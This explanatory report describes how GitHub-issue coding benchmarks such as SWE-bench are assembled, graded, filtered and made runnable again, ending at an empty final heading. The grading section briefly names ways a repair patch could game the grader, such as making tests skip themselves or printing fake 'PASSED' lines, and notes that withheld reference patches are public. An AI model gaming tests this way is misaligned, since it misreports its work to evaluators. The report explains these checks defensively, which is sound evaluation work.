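# How benchmarks built from GitHub issues are made, and how far their results generalise

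## What is a GitHub-issue benchmark, and what does one task contain?

A GitHub-issue benchmark is a set of programming tasks built from problems that people have reported to software projects on GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code and discuss changes to it. For each task, a repair agent (a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands) receives a user's report and the code as it stood just before the developers fixed the problem. The agent edits the code, and a grading program then runs tests on the result. The best-known of these benchmarks is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Most later ones follow its method.

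### How a project records its work

A project's code is kept in a repository, which is a folder of files together with the history of every change to them. Developers save each round of changes as a commit. Every commit has its own identifier, so anyone can restore the folder to its state at that commit.

An issue is a post in the project's public tracker, where a user describes a bug or asks for a feature. Some issues include an error message and a script that triggers it, while others are two vague sentences. To resolve an issue, a developer opens a pull request, which proposes a change to the code, and the project's maintainers review it before merging it into the main copy. Pull requests often mention the issue they resolve in a phrase such as "fixes #24", which benchmark builders use to match a problem with its solution. The change takes the form of a patch, a text file that lists the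 lines to remove and add.

Tests are small programs that call the project's code and compare the result with the expected one. A careful developer who fixes a bug also adds a test that triggers it, so that the bug cannot come back unnoticed. This habit makes the benchmarks possible because it leaves an automatic check for that particular bug.

Running those tests years later is often difficult, because nearly all software relies on particular versions of other people's libraries, called dependencies, and old code often breaks under newer versions. The operating system, libraries and settings that a piece of code needs are called its environment. Benchmark builders usually store the environment as a container image, a package that lets the same code run the same way on another machine.

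### One task, part by part

The task astropy-14365 comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy can read QDP ("Quick and Dandy Plot"), a plain-text table format. The sample file in Astropy's QDP documentation contains commands about measurement errors, such as `READ SERR 3`, and uses `NO` for missing values.

In issue 14363 a user complained that Astropy accepted these commands only in capitals, although the QDP program itself ignores case and people often type such files by hand. The user supplied a two-line file:

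```
read serr 1 2
1 0.5 1 0.5
```

Astropy crashed on it with the message "Unrecognized QDP line". The QDP program opened the same file without trouble.

The developers fixed the issue in pull request 14365, which the benchmark builders split in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the test patch. The remaining changes became the reference patch, which is the developers' fix and here alters two lines of one file. The first change adds the flag `re.IGNORECASE` to the pattern that Astropy uses to recognise commands and data, so that the pattern ignores case. The second converts each value to capitals before comparing it with `NO`, the missing-value marker. This second change is easy to overlook because the user wrote only about commands and the sample file has no missing values.

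To find out which tests are relevant to the problem, the builders ran the test file twice, once on the old code and once with the reference patch applied. One test, `test_roundtrip[True]`, failed the first time and passed the second, making it the task's only fail-to-pass test. Eight others passed both times. These are the pass-to-pass tests, which are there to catch fixes that break something else.

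| Part of the task | What it holds for astropy-14365 |
| --- | --- |
| Issue text | Title and body of issue 14363 |
| Base commit | The version of Astropy just before the fix |
| Reference patch | Two changed lines in `qdp.py` |
| Test patch | The developers' changes to `test_qdp.py` |
| Fail-to-pass list | 1 test |
| Pass-to-pass list | 8 tests |
| Environment | Python and libraries to suit that Astropy release |

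The agent receives the issue text and the code at the base commit. It does not get the reference patch, the test patch or the two lists. Many pass-to-pass tests are already in the old repository, so the agent can run them, but it does not know which ones will count. Because the dataset is public, keeping the withheld material secret depends on good conduct. The SWE-bench dataset guide includes a request not to look at the reference patch while solving the problem.

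This task is fairly small. The median reference patch in SWE-bench changes about 15 lines, usually within one function, and the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The means are higher, at 32.8 changed lines and 9.1 fail-to-pass tests, because a few tasks are much larger. In nearly every task, the codebase to search is large. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and Astropy's has about 800,000.

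The task needed only a small fix, but Claude 2, then Anthropic's leading model, failed it in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues had given it the file to edit. Claude 2 found the pattern for commands but rewrote it from capitals to lowercase, so Astropy would recognise `read serr` and reject `READ SERR`. The patch failed the fail-to-pass test and broke existing tests.

### How the grader reaches a verdict

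The grading program grades only the agent's patch, not how the agent arrived at it or any explanation that came with it. In Jimenez and colleagues' procedure, the program restores the code to the base commit, installs it in the task's environment, applies the test patch and then applies the agent's patch. It then runs the test files that the developers had changed and checks the log to see which tests passed. Since June 2024, the whole procedure has run inside containers.

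The rule is all or nothing. A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. The resolution rate follows directly:

resolution rate = resolved tasks ÷ all tasks in the benchmark

A patch that does not apply to the code scores zero, as does a run that crashes. Claude 2 resolved 110 of 2,294 tasks (4.8%) when it was given the right files for each one.

That single figure does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's patches by outcome, and 110 succeeded. The other 968 failed in different ways: 26 passed every fail-to-pass test but broke something that had worked before, 35 passed some of the fail-to-pass tests, 471 had no effect that the tests could detect, and 436 broke working features without fixing anything. The grading code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* labels a patch a partial success if it passes some of the fail-to-pass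 tests and all of the pass-to-pass tests, but does not count it as resolved.

The same code also sets several smaller rules for what counts as a pass. A test that never appears in the log normally counts as failed. A skipped fail-to-pass test also counts as failed, because otherwise a patch could pass by making the tests skip themselves, but a skipped pass-to-pass test does not count against the patch. The program also compares the log with the exit status of the test command, because a patch could print its own "PASSED" lines. For six JavaScript projects, only an explicit failure counts against the patch.

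The grader's results depend on the machine as well as the agent. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* has separate counts for likely infrastructure failures, such as a browser that never started, and for failures that could come from either the environment or the patch. Tasks in either count stay in the total.

### Plausible patches and correct patches

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, and correct if it also solves the reported problem. A patch can be plausible but incorrect when the tests don't check everything the report describes.

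An invented fix for the Astropy issue shows how. Suppose an agent leaves the old pattern for commands in place and adds a second spelling next to it:

```
(READ [TS]ERR|read [ts]err)
```

Suppose a patch treats `NO` and `no` the same way, and the hidden test gives Astropy a file entirely in lowercase. The new and old tests pass, so the grader marks the task as resolved. But a user who types `Read Serr 1 2` still gets the crash. The complaint was that QDP ignores case altogether, and this patch accepts only all uppercase or all lowercase.

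In real tasks, it is often less clear whether a patch is correct. One SWE-bench task concerns Requests, a library for fetching web pages, which crashed when a program passed it the name of a request method in a certain text encoding. SWE-Llama 13b, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for the benchmark, converted the name with Python's basic `str` function, while the developers had used their own helper function, which covers more cases. The model's patch passed all 6 fail-to-pass tests and all 75 pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues still called the model "lucky" and doubted that the fix would hold up later. Nobody showed that the fix was wrong, but passing the tests does not prove it correct. Tests can also reject a correct patch because it differs from the developers' own.

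So a resolution rate is strictly a rate of plausible patches. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that running tests is not enough by itself to guarantee reliable code.

### Why researchers turned to real issues

Before SWE-bench, the usual measure of programming ability was HumanEval, a 2021 set of short exercises in which a model completes one self-contained function. Jimenez and colleagues argued that existing benchmarks had become saturated, meaning the best models scored too high for the results to show their limits. A replacement had to be hard to solve but easy to check, two requirements that usually conflict. GitHub issues with merged fixes meet both, because the developers have already written the tests. People also keep filing new issues, so builders can in principle add tasks that are newer than a model's training data.

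Resolving real issues also involves difficulties that exercises leave out. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists reports that may be ambiguous or incomplete, code scattered over many files, and the conventions of the particular project. The task also differs from the one studied in older research on automated program repair. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) points out that an issue does not come with a test that triggers the bug, so the agent has to work out from prose what is going wrong. Some issues request new features instead of reporting bugs.

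In the first experiments, in 2023, a search program picked out some files and the model wrote a single patch without running anything. The best score was only 1.96%. The same team's next system, SWE-agent, added a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs its steps, and it reached 12.47% according to SWE-bench. By June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human annotators, and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. The 2% and 95% scores are not directly comparable, because the tasks changed along with the models and scaffolds, but the progress is still large.

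### What rests on the scores

Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, described SWE-bench as one of the benchmarks that AI laboratories love to list when they release a model. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the Verified score had become a standard metric in such releases, and the company tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. In a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a laboratory makes that a model is safe enough to deploy. A laboratory could underrate what a model can do unsupervised if its score is too low, and a company could trust patches nobody has read if the score is too high.

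Both uses assume that the score measures repair ability in general, which may not hold because of how the tasks are selected. Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests and kept 2,294, about 2.5%, after filtering for a linked issue, a change to the tests and a successful run. That percentage is a share of pull requests rather than of users' problems, since many pull requests never had an issue behind them and some issues were never addressed by one. A problem cannot become a task if nobody fixed it, if the fix did not change a test file, or if the old code no longer installs.

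Tasks can still be dropped after a benchmark is published. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, reports *SWE-bench Verified* results on 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it validated on its own machines. How well a score generalises to other bug reports depends on how closely the tasks that evaluators managed to run resemble those that were dropped.

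## How is an issue tracker filtered into benchmark tasks?

Jimenez and colleagues put their pull requests through seven requirements, one after another, but give an exact count at only three points.

| Requirement | What it mainly removes | Pull requests left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The project is one of 12 popular Python projects | Reports to every other project | 93,139 |
| The maintainers merged the pull request | Unresolved and rejected reports, questions, most duplicates | No count |
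| The pull request names an issue it resolves | Fixes committed without a link | No count |
| The pull request changes a test file | Fixes without tests | 11,407 |
| The old code installs and its tests run | Reports on code that no longer works | About half of the 11,407 |
| No test stops at a missing name | Many requests for new functions | No count |
| At least one test goes from fail to pass | Changes that the tests cannot detect | 2,294 |

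### From popular projects to 93,139 pull requests

The builders started with the 100 most downloaded packages of August 2023 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They found the GitHub repository behind each one and checked that its licence allowed free use. They wanted popular projects because these tend to have good documentation, clear rules for contributors and plenty of tests, which make them easier to turn into tasks. But popular projects are unlike most software, and bug reports to small or neglected projects could not be included. The paper does not explain how the 100 packages were narrowed down to the 12 projects in the benchmark.

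The builders then downloaded every pull request from those 12 repositories. They got 16,914 from Django, a framework for building websites, and 1,004 from seaborn, a plotting library.

### Merged, linked and accompanied by tests

Next, a script kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it named an issue that it resolved, and it changed a test file. That left 11,407, or 12.2%. The paper has no separate count for each condition.

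Requiring a merged fix removes every report that is still waiting for one. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) reports that 4,008 of 11,762 GitHub issues (34%) about Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis, were still open. Half of the closed issues had closed within about 15 days, while the slowest tenth took more than 16 months. A benchmark made only from recent issues will therefore over-represent problems that developers deal with quickly.

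Not every closed issue has a fix. Maintainers also close questions that someone has answered, duplicates, and requests they decide against. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. For *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 3,077 closed issues from MCP server projects. A language model classified 1,620 of them as bug reports and the rest, nearly half, as something else. Among the bug reports, a search flagged 133 that maintainers had closed as "not planned" and 15 that contained the phrase "duplicate of". The researchers read all 148 and restored eight that were genuine faults.

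SWE-bench does not screen out questions and duplicates, but it hardly needs to, because a question seldom leads to a merged code change. Feature requests get through if the developers implemented them. Sorting reports by the tracker's own categories would have been risky anyway. Researchers at Saarland University read more than 7,000 reports from five projects and judged 33.8% to be misclassified, because they had led to a new feature, a documentation update or an internal clean-up rather than a bug fix.

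SWE-bench's script links a pull request to an issue by searching the pull request's title, description and commit messages for an issue number directly after a word such as "fixes", "closes" or "resolves", as in "fixes #24". A mention such as "see #24" doesn't count. If a pull request resolves several issues, the script joins their texts into one problem statement. Two reports of the same bug can therefore end up in the same task if the developer listed both, but an unlisted duplicate is left out.

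A pull request passes the check for tests if it edits any file with a word like "test" in its path, whatever the edit does. The check removes fixes that came without a test, which are probably most common where a test is awkward to write, as with a wrong colour in a chart or a confusing line in the documentation. Jimenez and colleagues dropped this requirement when they collected training data for SWE-Llama, since tests are needed for grading but not for training. They gathered about 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other projects.

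### Running the tests before and after the fix

To check the 11,407 candidates, the builders had to run old versions of each project's code. They set up one environment by hand for each release version of a project and used it for all the candidates from that version. A program then ran each candidate's tests without and with the reference patch, as it did for the Astropy task, and dropped the candidate if any step failed. This removed roughly half of the candidates, though the share varied somewhat between projects.

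If about half of all candidates ran successfully, some 5,700 were left. Only 2,294 became tasks, so the two remaining checks, which use only the test logs, must have removed around 3,400 candidates whose code ran. That is about 60% of the candidates that ran, a larger share than the half removed because their code would not run.

The first log check looks for two Python errors, `ImportError` and `AttributeError`, in the run before the fix. They often mean that a test calls something that does not exist yet. Suppose a user asks for a way to save a table as a spreadsheet, and the developers add a function called `to_xlsx` and a test that calls it. An agent could write a working function, name it `export_excel`, and fail the test. Jimenez and colleagues considered such tasks close to impossible, even for people, and removed them.

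Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *SWE-Factory* when they automated the before-and-after check. They compared its verdicts on 1,030 candidate tasks with human ones. The automatic check accepted every task that the humans accepted, but 8% of the tasks it accepted were wrongly accepted. In all of those, the tests could not start before the fix because a function or library was missing. Guo and colleagues also concluded that leaving such tasks in would make models look worse than they are. So the exclusion is reasonable, but it removes many requests for new features and, taken literally, any ordinary bug whose symptom happens to be an `AttributeError`.

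The last check requires at least one fail-to-pass test. This excludes problems that need no code change, such as an error in a manual page. It also excludes some real bugs. If a program crashes only on Windows and the builders' machine runs Linux, the new test passes even before the fix.

### Fixes that the links do not reveal

The steps so far depend on a link between an issue and its fix. Taraghi and colleagues measured how often that link is missing in an earlier collection of 407 closed issues from 107 MCP servers. They first queried GitHub's programming interface (API) for events that connect an issue to a pull request or a commit. These events cover more kinds of link than SWE-bench's keywords because they include plain cross-references. The query returned candidate fixes for 102 issues, and after reading the discussions and code changes, they confirmed fixes for 99.

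Two of them then searched the other 305 issues by hand for a pull request or commit named as the fix, a version said to contain it, or a maintainer's remark that a recent release included it. Where they had only a version number, they examined the commits around that release until one matched the report. They found 122 more fixes, which raised the total from the 99 found by the API search to 221.

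| Closed MCP issues | Number | Share of 407 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API search gave a candidate fix | 102 | 25% |
| Candidate confirmed | 99 | 24% |
| Further fixes found by hand | 122 | 30% |
| All issues with a verified fix | 221 | 54% |
| No verified fix | 186 | 46% |

The researchers repeated the procedure on 452 other issues and got a similar result. They confirmed fixes for 220 of the issues (48.7%), 85 through the automatic search and 135 through the manual search.

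Only 148 of the first 221 fixes came through pull requests. Developers committed the other 73 directly, so a benchmark builder who starts from pull requests would miss them. MCP servers are an unfavourable case, because Anthropic introduced the protocol only in November 2024 and a project needed just 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 10 forks (copies made by other users) to qualify. Long-established projects such as Django probably keep better records.

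Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?*, tested the keyword rule on a wider range of projects. They labelled 1,051 issues from 699 repositories by hand, identifying which linked pull request, if any, was the fix. They estimate that a strict rule, which accepts a merged pull request only if it claims to fix, close or resolve the issue, finds 64.7% of fixes and that 96.1% of its picks are correct. In the labelled sample, which contains extra difficult cases, the strict rule found 41.2% of fixes and 84.3% of its picks were correct. A looser rule, which accepts any merged pull request that mentions the issue, found 91.5% of fixes in the same sample, but only 71.9% of its picks were correct.

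A pull request can be linked to an issue that it does not fix. In one project, a merged pull request contains "Fixes #2617", although its author writes that it "does not fix the slowness in itself". Mahmud and colleagues estimate that for about 5% of issues with a merged pull request, none of the merged pull requests actually fixes the issue. Running the tests does not catch this, because a pull request that adds something related to the issue can include a test that fails before the change and passes after it. The agent then has to pass a test for work that the issue never described. Mahmud and colleagues also cite an audit with the PAIChecker tool that found mismatches between issue and pull request in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, even though people had screened those tasks.

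Better software for choosing the fix changes the trade-off, but a builder who wants clean tasks will still lose some good ones. Mahmud and colleagues gave the issue records to several language models. For every 1,000 issues with a merged pull request, they project that Claude Sonnet 5 would keep 40 wrong fixes and miss 32 real ones, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B would keep 55 wrong fixes and miss 6 real ones.

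Even a verified fix may be unusable. In the MCP study, 24 of the 221 fixes were too large or too mixed for the researchers to isolate one repair. The median patch among those 24 changed 1,732.5 lines, compared with 46 for the rest, and one changed 13,134 lines across 66 files.

### Do linked fixes resemble the others?

Missing links would do little harm if they were missing at random, since the remaining fixes would still be a fair sample. Bug-prediction researchers worried about this long before SWE-bench, because they too depend on matching reports with code changes. *Fair and Balanced?* (Bird, Bachmann and colleagues, 2009) compared all the bugs that several projects had marked as fixed with those that a commit message mentioned. The linked share ranged from 8% in the office suite OpenOffice to 55% in the programming tool NetBeans.

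The linked bugs were a biased sample of the fixed bugs. In the Apache web server, 63% of the fixed "minor" bugs had a link, compared with 15% of the fixed "blocker" bugs, the most severe category. Bird and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they assumed developers handle severe bugs with more care. They also found that severe bugs tended to be linked less often in the desktop system Gnome and in their own data on Eclipse, a programming tool. The people who closed the linked bugs also tended to be more experienced. In Eclipse, they had a median of 457 earlier fixes, compared with 188 for all fixed bugs. AspectJ, a smaller project, showed neither pattern.

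Strict rules for issue records may not prevent bias. Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010), in *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, found biases even in a commercial project that enforced such rules.

These studies are old, and the projects in them linked bugs through commit messages. GitHub now closes an issue automatically when the maintainers merge a pull request with the right keyword, which gives developers a reason to include the keyword. But if severe bugs still go unlinked more often than other bugs, perhaps because people fix them in a hurry, then SWE-bench contains too few of them, and readers could not tell this from its published counts.

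The link can also be missing because no user ever reported the bug. *Using Developer Discussions to Guide Fixing Bugs in Software* (2022) matched only 3,028 of 58,287 known bug fixes, about 5%, with reports on GitHub. Developers also find bugs through testing and code review, and fix them without opening an issue. A benchmark built from issues therefore covers the bugs that developers missed and someone reported.

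### Why the losses compound

A report has to pass every filter to become a task, so the retention rates multiply. In SWE-bench, 12.2% of the pull requests passed the first script and 20.1% of those passed the execution checks:

12.2% × 20.1% ≈ 2.5%

Filters that each look lenient can together remove almost all issues. For example, five successive filters that each keep half of the issues leave about 3% of the original set.

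Filtering also magnifies differences between projects. Django and Matplotlib, a plotting library, had nearly the same number of pull requests, but Django ended up with 850 tasks and Matplotlib with 184.

| Stage | Django | Matplotlib |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests collected | 16,914 | 16,545 |
| Merged, linked and with tests | 2,880 (17.0%) | 1,057 (6.4%) |
| Passed the execution checks | 850 (29.5% of those) | 184 (17.4% of those) |
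| Overall retention rate | 5.0% | 1.1% |

Django did better by a factor of 2.7 at the first filtering stage and 1.7 at the second, or about 4.5 overall. Its extra weight in the benchmark came from the combined effect of the filters rather than a deliberate choice, and the filters could favour one kind of bug over another in the same way.

The MCP figures allow a rough estimate of the share of users' reports, rather than of pull requests, that could become tasks. Of 407 closed issues, 148 had a fix in a pull request. If closing keywords identify 64.7% of those, as Mahmud and colleagues estimate for other projects, 96 remain. If 20.1% of these pass the execution checks, as in SWE-bench, that leaves 19 tasks, or 5% of the closed issues. This is only an illustration, because it combines figures from very different projects. It also leaves out the requirement for a changed test file and all the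 issues that are still open, both of which would lower the share.

Benchmark papers usually describe the tasks they keep much more fully than the ones they discard. Jimenez and colleagues report the average length of the issue text, the size of the codebase, the number of files, functions and lines changed, and the number of tests, mostly by project. For the 90,845 discarded pull requests, they give enough information to work out how many were removed at each of two stages, and they report that about half of the candidates failed to run. They don't compare the discarded pull requests with the tasks on length, age or difficulty, or say how many were discarded for lacking a link and how many for lacking a test.

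Taraghi and colleagues report their filtering more openly, giving the number left after every step from 13,875 server records to the final 60 tasks and publishing their review decisions. They also acknowledge that the language model that first sorted the issues may have thrown out suitable ones, which later checks could not recover because nobody looked at the discarded issues.

Bird and colleagues showed how to study the effects of such losses. They could not identify every commit that fixed a bug, but the bug tracker listed every fixed bug with its severity and history, so they could compare the bugs linked to commits with the rest. Researchers could do the same for SWE-bench, since the projects' trackers are public. They would need those trackers because the repository copies that Jimenez and colleagues saved contain the code and its history but no issues or pull requests.

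## What does it take to make an old repository run again?

About half of SWE-bench's 11,407 candidates dropped out because the builders could not install the old code or run its tests. A repository contains little of the software its code depends on. To run the tests, someone has to rebuild the environment and find the right command. Projects usually describe both in a README file or a contributors' guide, but often poorly. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 68% of developers called incomplete documentation of installation and release a significant problem.

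### Why old code stops running

Most failures come from dependencies. A developer can pin a dependency to an exact version, such as `numpy==1.22.3`, but many projects list only `numpy`, so the installer fetches the newest release. That release worked with the code at the time of the commit. Years later, the same command fetches newer versions, some of which no longer have the functions that the old code calls. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) calls this "dependency version drift".

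Pinning a dependency's version does not help when the package can no longer be downloaded, because its owner has deleted the release or the server has closed or changed its security rules. *On the Reproducibility of Quantum Software Defect Datasets* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues on older bug collections, in which 93.9% of failed reproductions were related to dependencies. In some of these failures, Maven, a tool that downloads libraries for Java projects, could no longer open a secure connection to its server. In others, an add-on for Gradle, a similar tool, was no longer available.

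Old code may also need a version of its language that is no longer supported. Most bugs in Defects4J, a well-known collection of Java bugs, need Java 6 or earlier, which Oracle stopped supporting in 2018. Some Python packages need programs that Python's installer does not provide, such as the drawing tool Graphviz. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) lists other common causes of failure. Some repositories contain several projects, and the installer starts in the wrong folder. Others need packages from a private server that requires a password.

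Once the code is installed, the builder still has to find the right test command and interpret its output. In a compiled language such as C++, the command must also rebuild the program after each patch, or the tests will run the old version. C++ projects use several test tools that print their results differently, and in Scala the names and order of the tests can change between runs.

### One dependency without a version number

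Suppose a project's `req.txt`, the list of packages it needs, includes `numpy` with no version, and the code uses `np.float`, an old alias for Python's built-in `float` type. When a user files an issue on 11 April 2022, `pip install -r req.txt` installs NumPy 1.22, in which the alias still works. NumPy 1.24 removed the alias in December 2022. If a benchmark builder runs the same command now, every test that reaches this code stops with an `AttributeError`, with or without the reference patch. If the developers' new test is one of them, it never passes, and the candidate is excluded even though nothing is wrong with the report or the fix.

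Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, solve this with `uv`, a replacement for `pip` that accepts a cut-off date:

```
uv pip install -r req.txt --exclude-newer 2022-04-11
```

The installer now ignores every later release and picks NumPy 1.22 again. It applies the same date to the packages that NumPy and the others depend on, which projects rarely list. Zhang and colleagues get the same effect by redirecting `pip` to their own server, which offers only releases published by the date of the base commit. They call this a "time-machine" and report that it greatly improved their success rate.

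A cut-off date also preserves bugs that a dependency caused. If a new NumPy release broke the project and a user reported the problem the next day, the release falls before the cut-off, so the failure still appears.

But the date only affects packages that `pip` or `uv` installs, and it cannot bring back a deleted one. The builder has to choose the language version separately. SetUpAgent, the system that Vergopoulos and colleagues built, chooses it from the project's stated version limits and the date of the issue. For *SWE-rebench* (2025), the predecessor of SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues also recorded the exact version of every package after each successful installation, so that later users would not have to work out the versions again.

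### Building environments by hand

Someone setting up a project by hand reads the instructions, runs the commands, installs whatever the error shows is missing, and tries again. Zhang and colleagues point out that SWE-bench's one environment per release version is still coarse, because two commits from the same release may need different libraries.

SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 Python tasks for training agents, reports more than 200 hours of work on environments. That averages about five minutes per task, but over 18 hours for each of the 11 projects the tasks come from. Once a project runs, adding more tasks from it takes little extra work, which gives builders a strong reason to take many tasks from a few projects. Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several languages, took 68 expert annotators about a year for 1,632 tasks, including the time spent checking them. AgentIssue-Bench took about 500 hours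 for 50 tasks drawn from AI agent software.

Part of the work is turning the test output into results. With the right option, pytest, the usual test tool for Python, prints a line for each test:

```
PASSED tests/test_vis.py::test_to_ucsc_colorstring
```

A log parser is a short program that reads such lines and records which tests passed. A parser for pytest does not work on Django, which has its own test runner, so somebody has to write another one. Guo and colleagues avoid parsers by using the exit code, a number that a command returns when it ends. Test tools return zero if everything passed and another number otherwise. The researchers read 2,085 test logs by hand and agreed with the exit code every time. However, because one code covers the whole run, it cannot identify the fail-to-pass tests by name, and a single unrelated failure makes the run count as failed.

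Finally, the builder has to remove flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, usually by running the tests several times and keeping only tasks whose results never change. Badertdinov and colleagues ran their V2 candidates three times and dropped 970 of 33,049, or 2.9%. Three runs catch the flakiest tests, but a test that fails one time in twenty still has an 86% chance of passing all three.

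### How older bug collections were built and how they aged

Researchers in automated program repair faced the same difficulties long before SWE-bench. *BugSwarm* (2019) reports that Defects4J had 395 bugs from six large Java projects and Bugs.jar had 1,158 from eight Apache projects.

BugSwarm was designed to keep growing, so it draws on records from continuous integration (CI), a service that rebuilds a project and runs its tests whenever someone changes the code. A CI configuration file lists build steps that a machine has already run. BugSwarm reruns these builds in container images that match the original machine, while another collection, Bears, tried every build in the same environment. Both reproduced only about 7% of the builds they tried. *GitBug-Actions* (Saavedra, Silva and Monperrus, 2024) also cites a review that found 96.4% of BugSwarm unsuitable for studying repair, because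 of duplicates, missing failing tests and changes outside the source code.

Saavedra and colleagues built their own tool on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, and tried it on projects in the language Go.

| Step in GitBug-Actions | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| Go repositories with at least 50 stars and under 200 MB | 21,891 repositories |
| One GitHub Actions workflow that runs tests | 3,465 repositories |
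| Tests ran on the researchers' machine | 1,626 repositories |
| Bug fixes found among 9,567 commits from January 2023 | 33 fixes from 20 repositories |
| Same results in five runs, without internet access | 21 fixes from 13 repositories |

The last step removed six fixes because their tests were flaky and another six because they could not run offline. The researchers then read the remaining 21 and judged 17 good enough for a real benchmark. The search covered only one month of commits, so a longer one would find more. But more than half of the repositories with a suitable workflow failed during installation or testing, even though their own developers had written the workflow.

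The offline requirement is strict because older collections had decayed. Saavedra and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and Rubio-González in which between 26.6% and 96.9% of bugs could still be reproduced, depending on the collection. Defects4J may be an exception, since *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) cites a study of five Java collections that reproduced every bug in Defects4J 2.0. *On the Reproducibility of Quantum Software Defect Datasets* reports that 62.6% of the bugs in the older collections failed to reproduce at least once. In Bugs4Q, a collection of bugs in quantum-computing programs, 83.8% did so within three years. Quantum-computing libraries change quickly, so the Bugs4Q figure is probably close to a worst case.

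*From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025), a survey of bug collections, names inaccessible dependencies as the main reason for such failures and recommends storing copies of them. Container images do this, but those for the 32,079 tasks of SWE-rebench V2 occupy 26.36 TiB, or about 0.84 GiB per task. Tests can still break if they contact a website that changes or closes, so Badertdinov and colleagues plan to rebuild the environments periodically.

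### Handing the installation to a language model

Since 2025, several groups have had language models do the work that people did for SWE-bench. SetUpAgent, which handles Python projects, shows how this usually goes:

1. It collects the README, the contributors' guide, the CI files and any web pages they link to, and a model extracts the installation and test commands.
2. It runs the commands in a clean container.
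3. If something fails, it gives the model the relevant part of the error message and asks for a correction, for up to four rounds.
4. It accepts the environment if the model judges the test output to be sound and at least 95% of the tests pass.

When Vergopoulos and colleagues tested it, it produced a working environment for 44 of 154 applications (28.6%) and 514 of 2,377 packages (21.6%). For further issues from the successful projects, it could start from commands that had already worked, and it succeeded on 58.5% of those from applications and 71.5% of those from packages. Of the 44 applications, it set up 33 when it could read only the CI files, 15 when it could read only text documents, and 11 without the rounds of correction.

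SWE-Factory, the system of Guo and colleagues, splits the work among four agents and also starts from the nearest earlier version that worked. The first SWE-rebench used a cheaper method, in which a model read the files and wrote up to three recipes without exploring the project. It then used one recipe for all tasks from the same release version. SWE-rebench V2 lets an agent explore the project, but only once per repository, at the commit of the most recent task. Every older task from that repository has to run with the same commands. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a compromise between the two, in which an agent builds environments for at most ten pull requests per repository and the other pull requests run in the nearest available environment.

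RepoLaunch, by a Microsoft team, builds a separate environment for every task. One agent installs the project, another checks the result, and a third writes the test commands and the log parser. The first version supplied the Python tasks of SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark that its makers keep adding to. The new version, described in Li, Li and colleagues (2026), *RepoLaunch*, also covers other languages and Windows.

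| System | What the builders counted | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SetUpAgent | Python repositories with a working environment | 20 to 30% |
| SetUpAgent | Further tasks from those repositories | 55 to 75% |
| SWE-Factory | Issues from 12 well-known projects that became valid tasks | 269 of 671 (40.1%) |
| SWE-rebench | Python repositories with at least one working recipe | 31% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Repositories in 20 languages with at least one fail-to-pass task | 4,006 of 21,692 (18.5%) |
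| RepoLaunch (2026) | Tasks in six languages on Linux whose code was built | 2,698 of 3,320 (81.3%) |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems because their criteria for success differ. SWE-Factory's figure includes the requirement for a fail-to-pass test, while RepoLaunch's does not. SWE-Factory's agents considered 57.2% of the environments finished. RepoLaunch requires most tests to pass, including those of the main features, whereas SetUpAgent requires 95% to pass. Li and colleagues checked 100 accepted environments by hand and found two incomplete, so RepoLaunch's looser rule seems to do little harm.

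Much of the remaining difference comes from spending. RepoLaunch ran on GPT-5, with up to 60 steps for the installation alone, and cost about $1.70 per task. SWE-Factory's best run used a smaller model and cost $0.045 per issue. The agent in SWE-rebench V2 cost about $0.09 per repository, or $1,900 in total. V2 had 583,809 candidate tasks at that stage, so building a separate environment for each at RepoLaunch's average cost would have taken about a million dollars.

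Badertdinov and colleagues also measured how much repeated attempts help. They took 103 tasks from existing benchmarks, all with manual setup instructions known to work, and counted an automatic setup as a success only if it gave exactly the same fail-to-pass tests. Their best agent succeeded on 27.1% of the tasks with one attempt and 62.7% with ten. A fixed sequence of model calls without exploration rose only from 12.1% to 15.7%. So a large share of the repositories that V2 discarded could probably run, but its builders chose to try more repositories rather than make more attempts on each. Even with ten attempts, the best agent failed on more than a third of the tasks, all of which people had already got working.

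### How well agents install projects on their own

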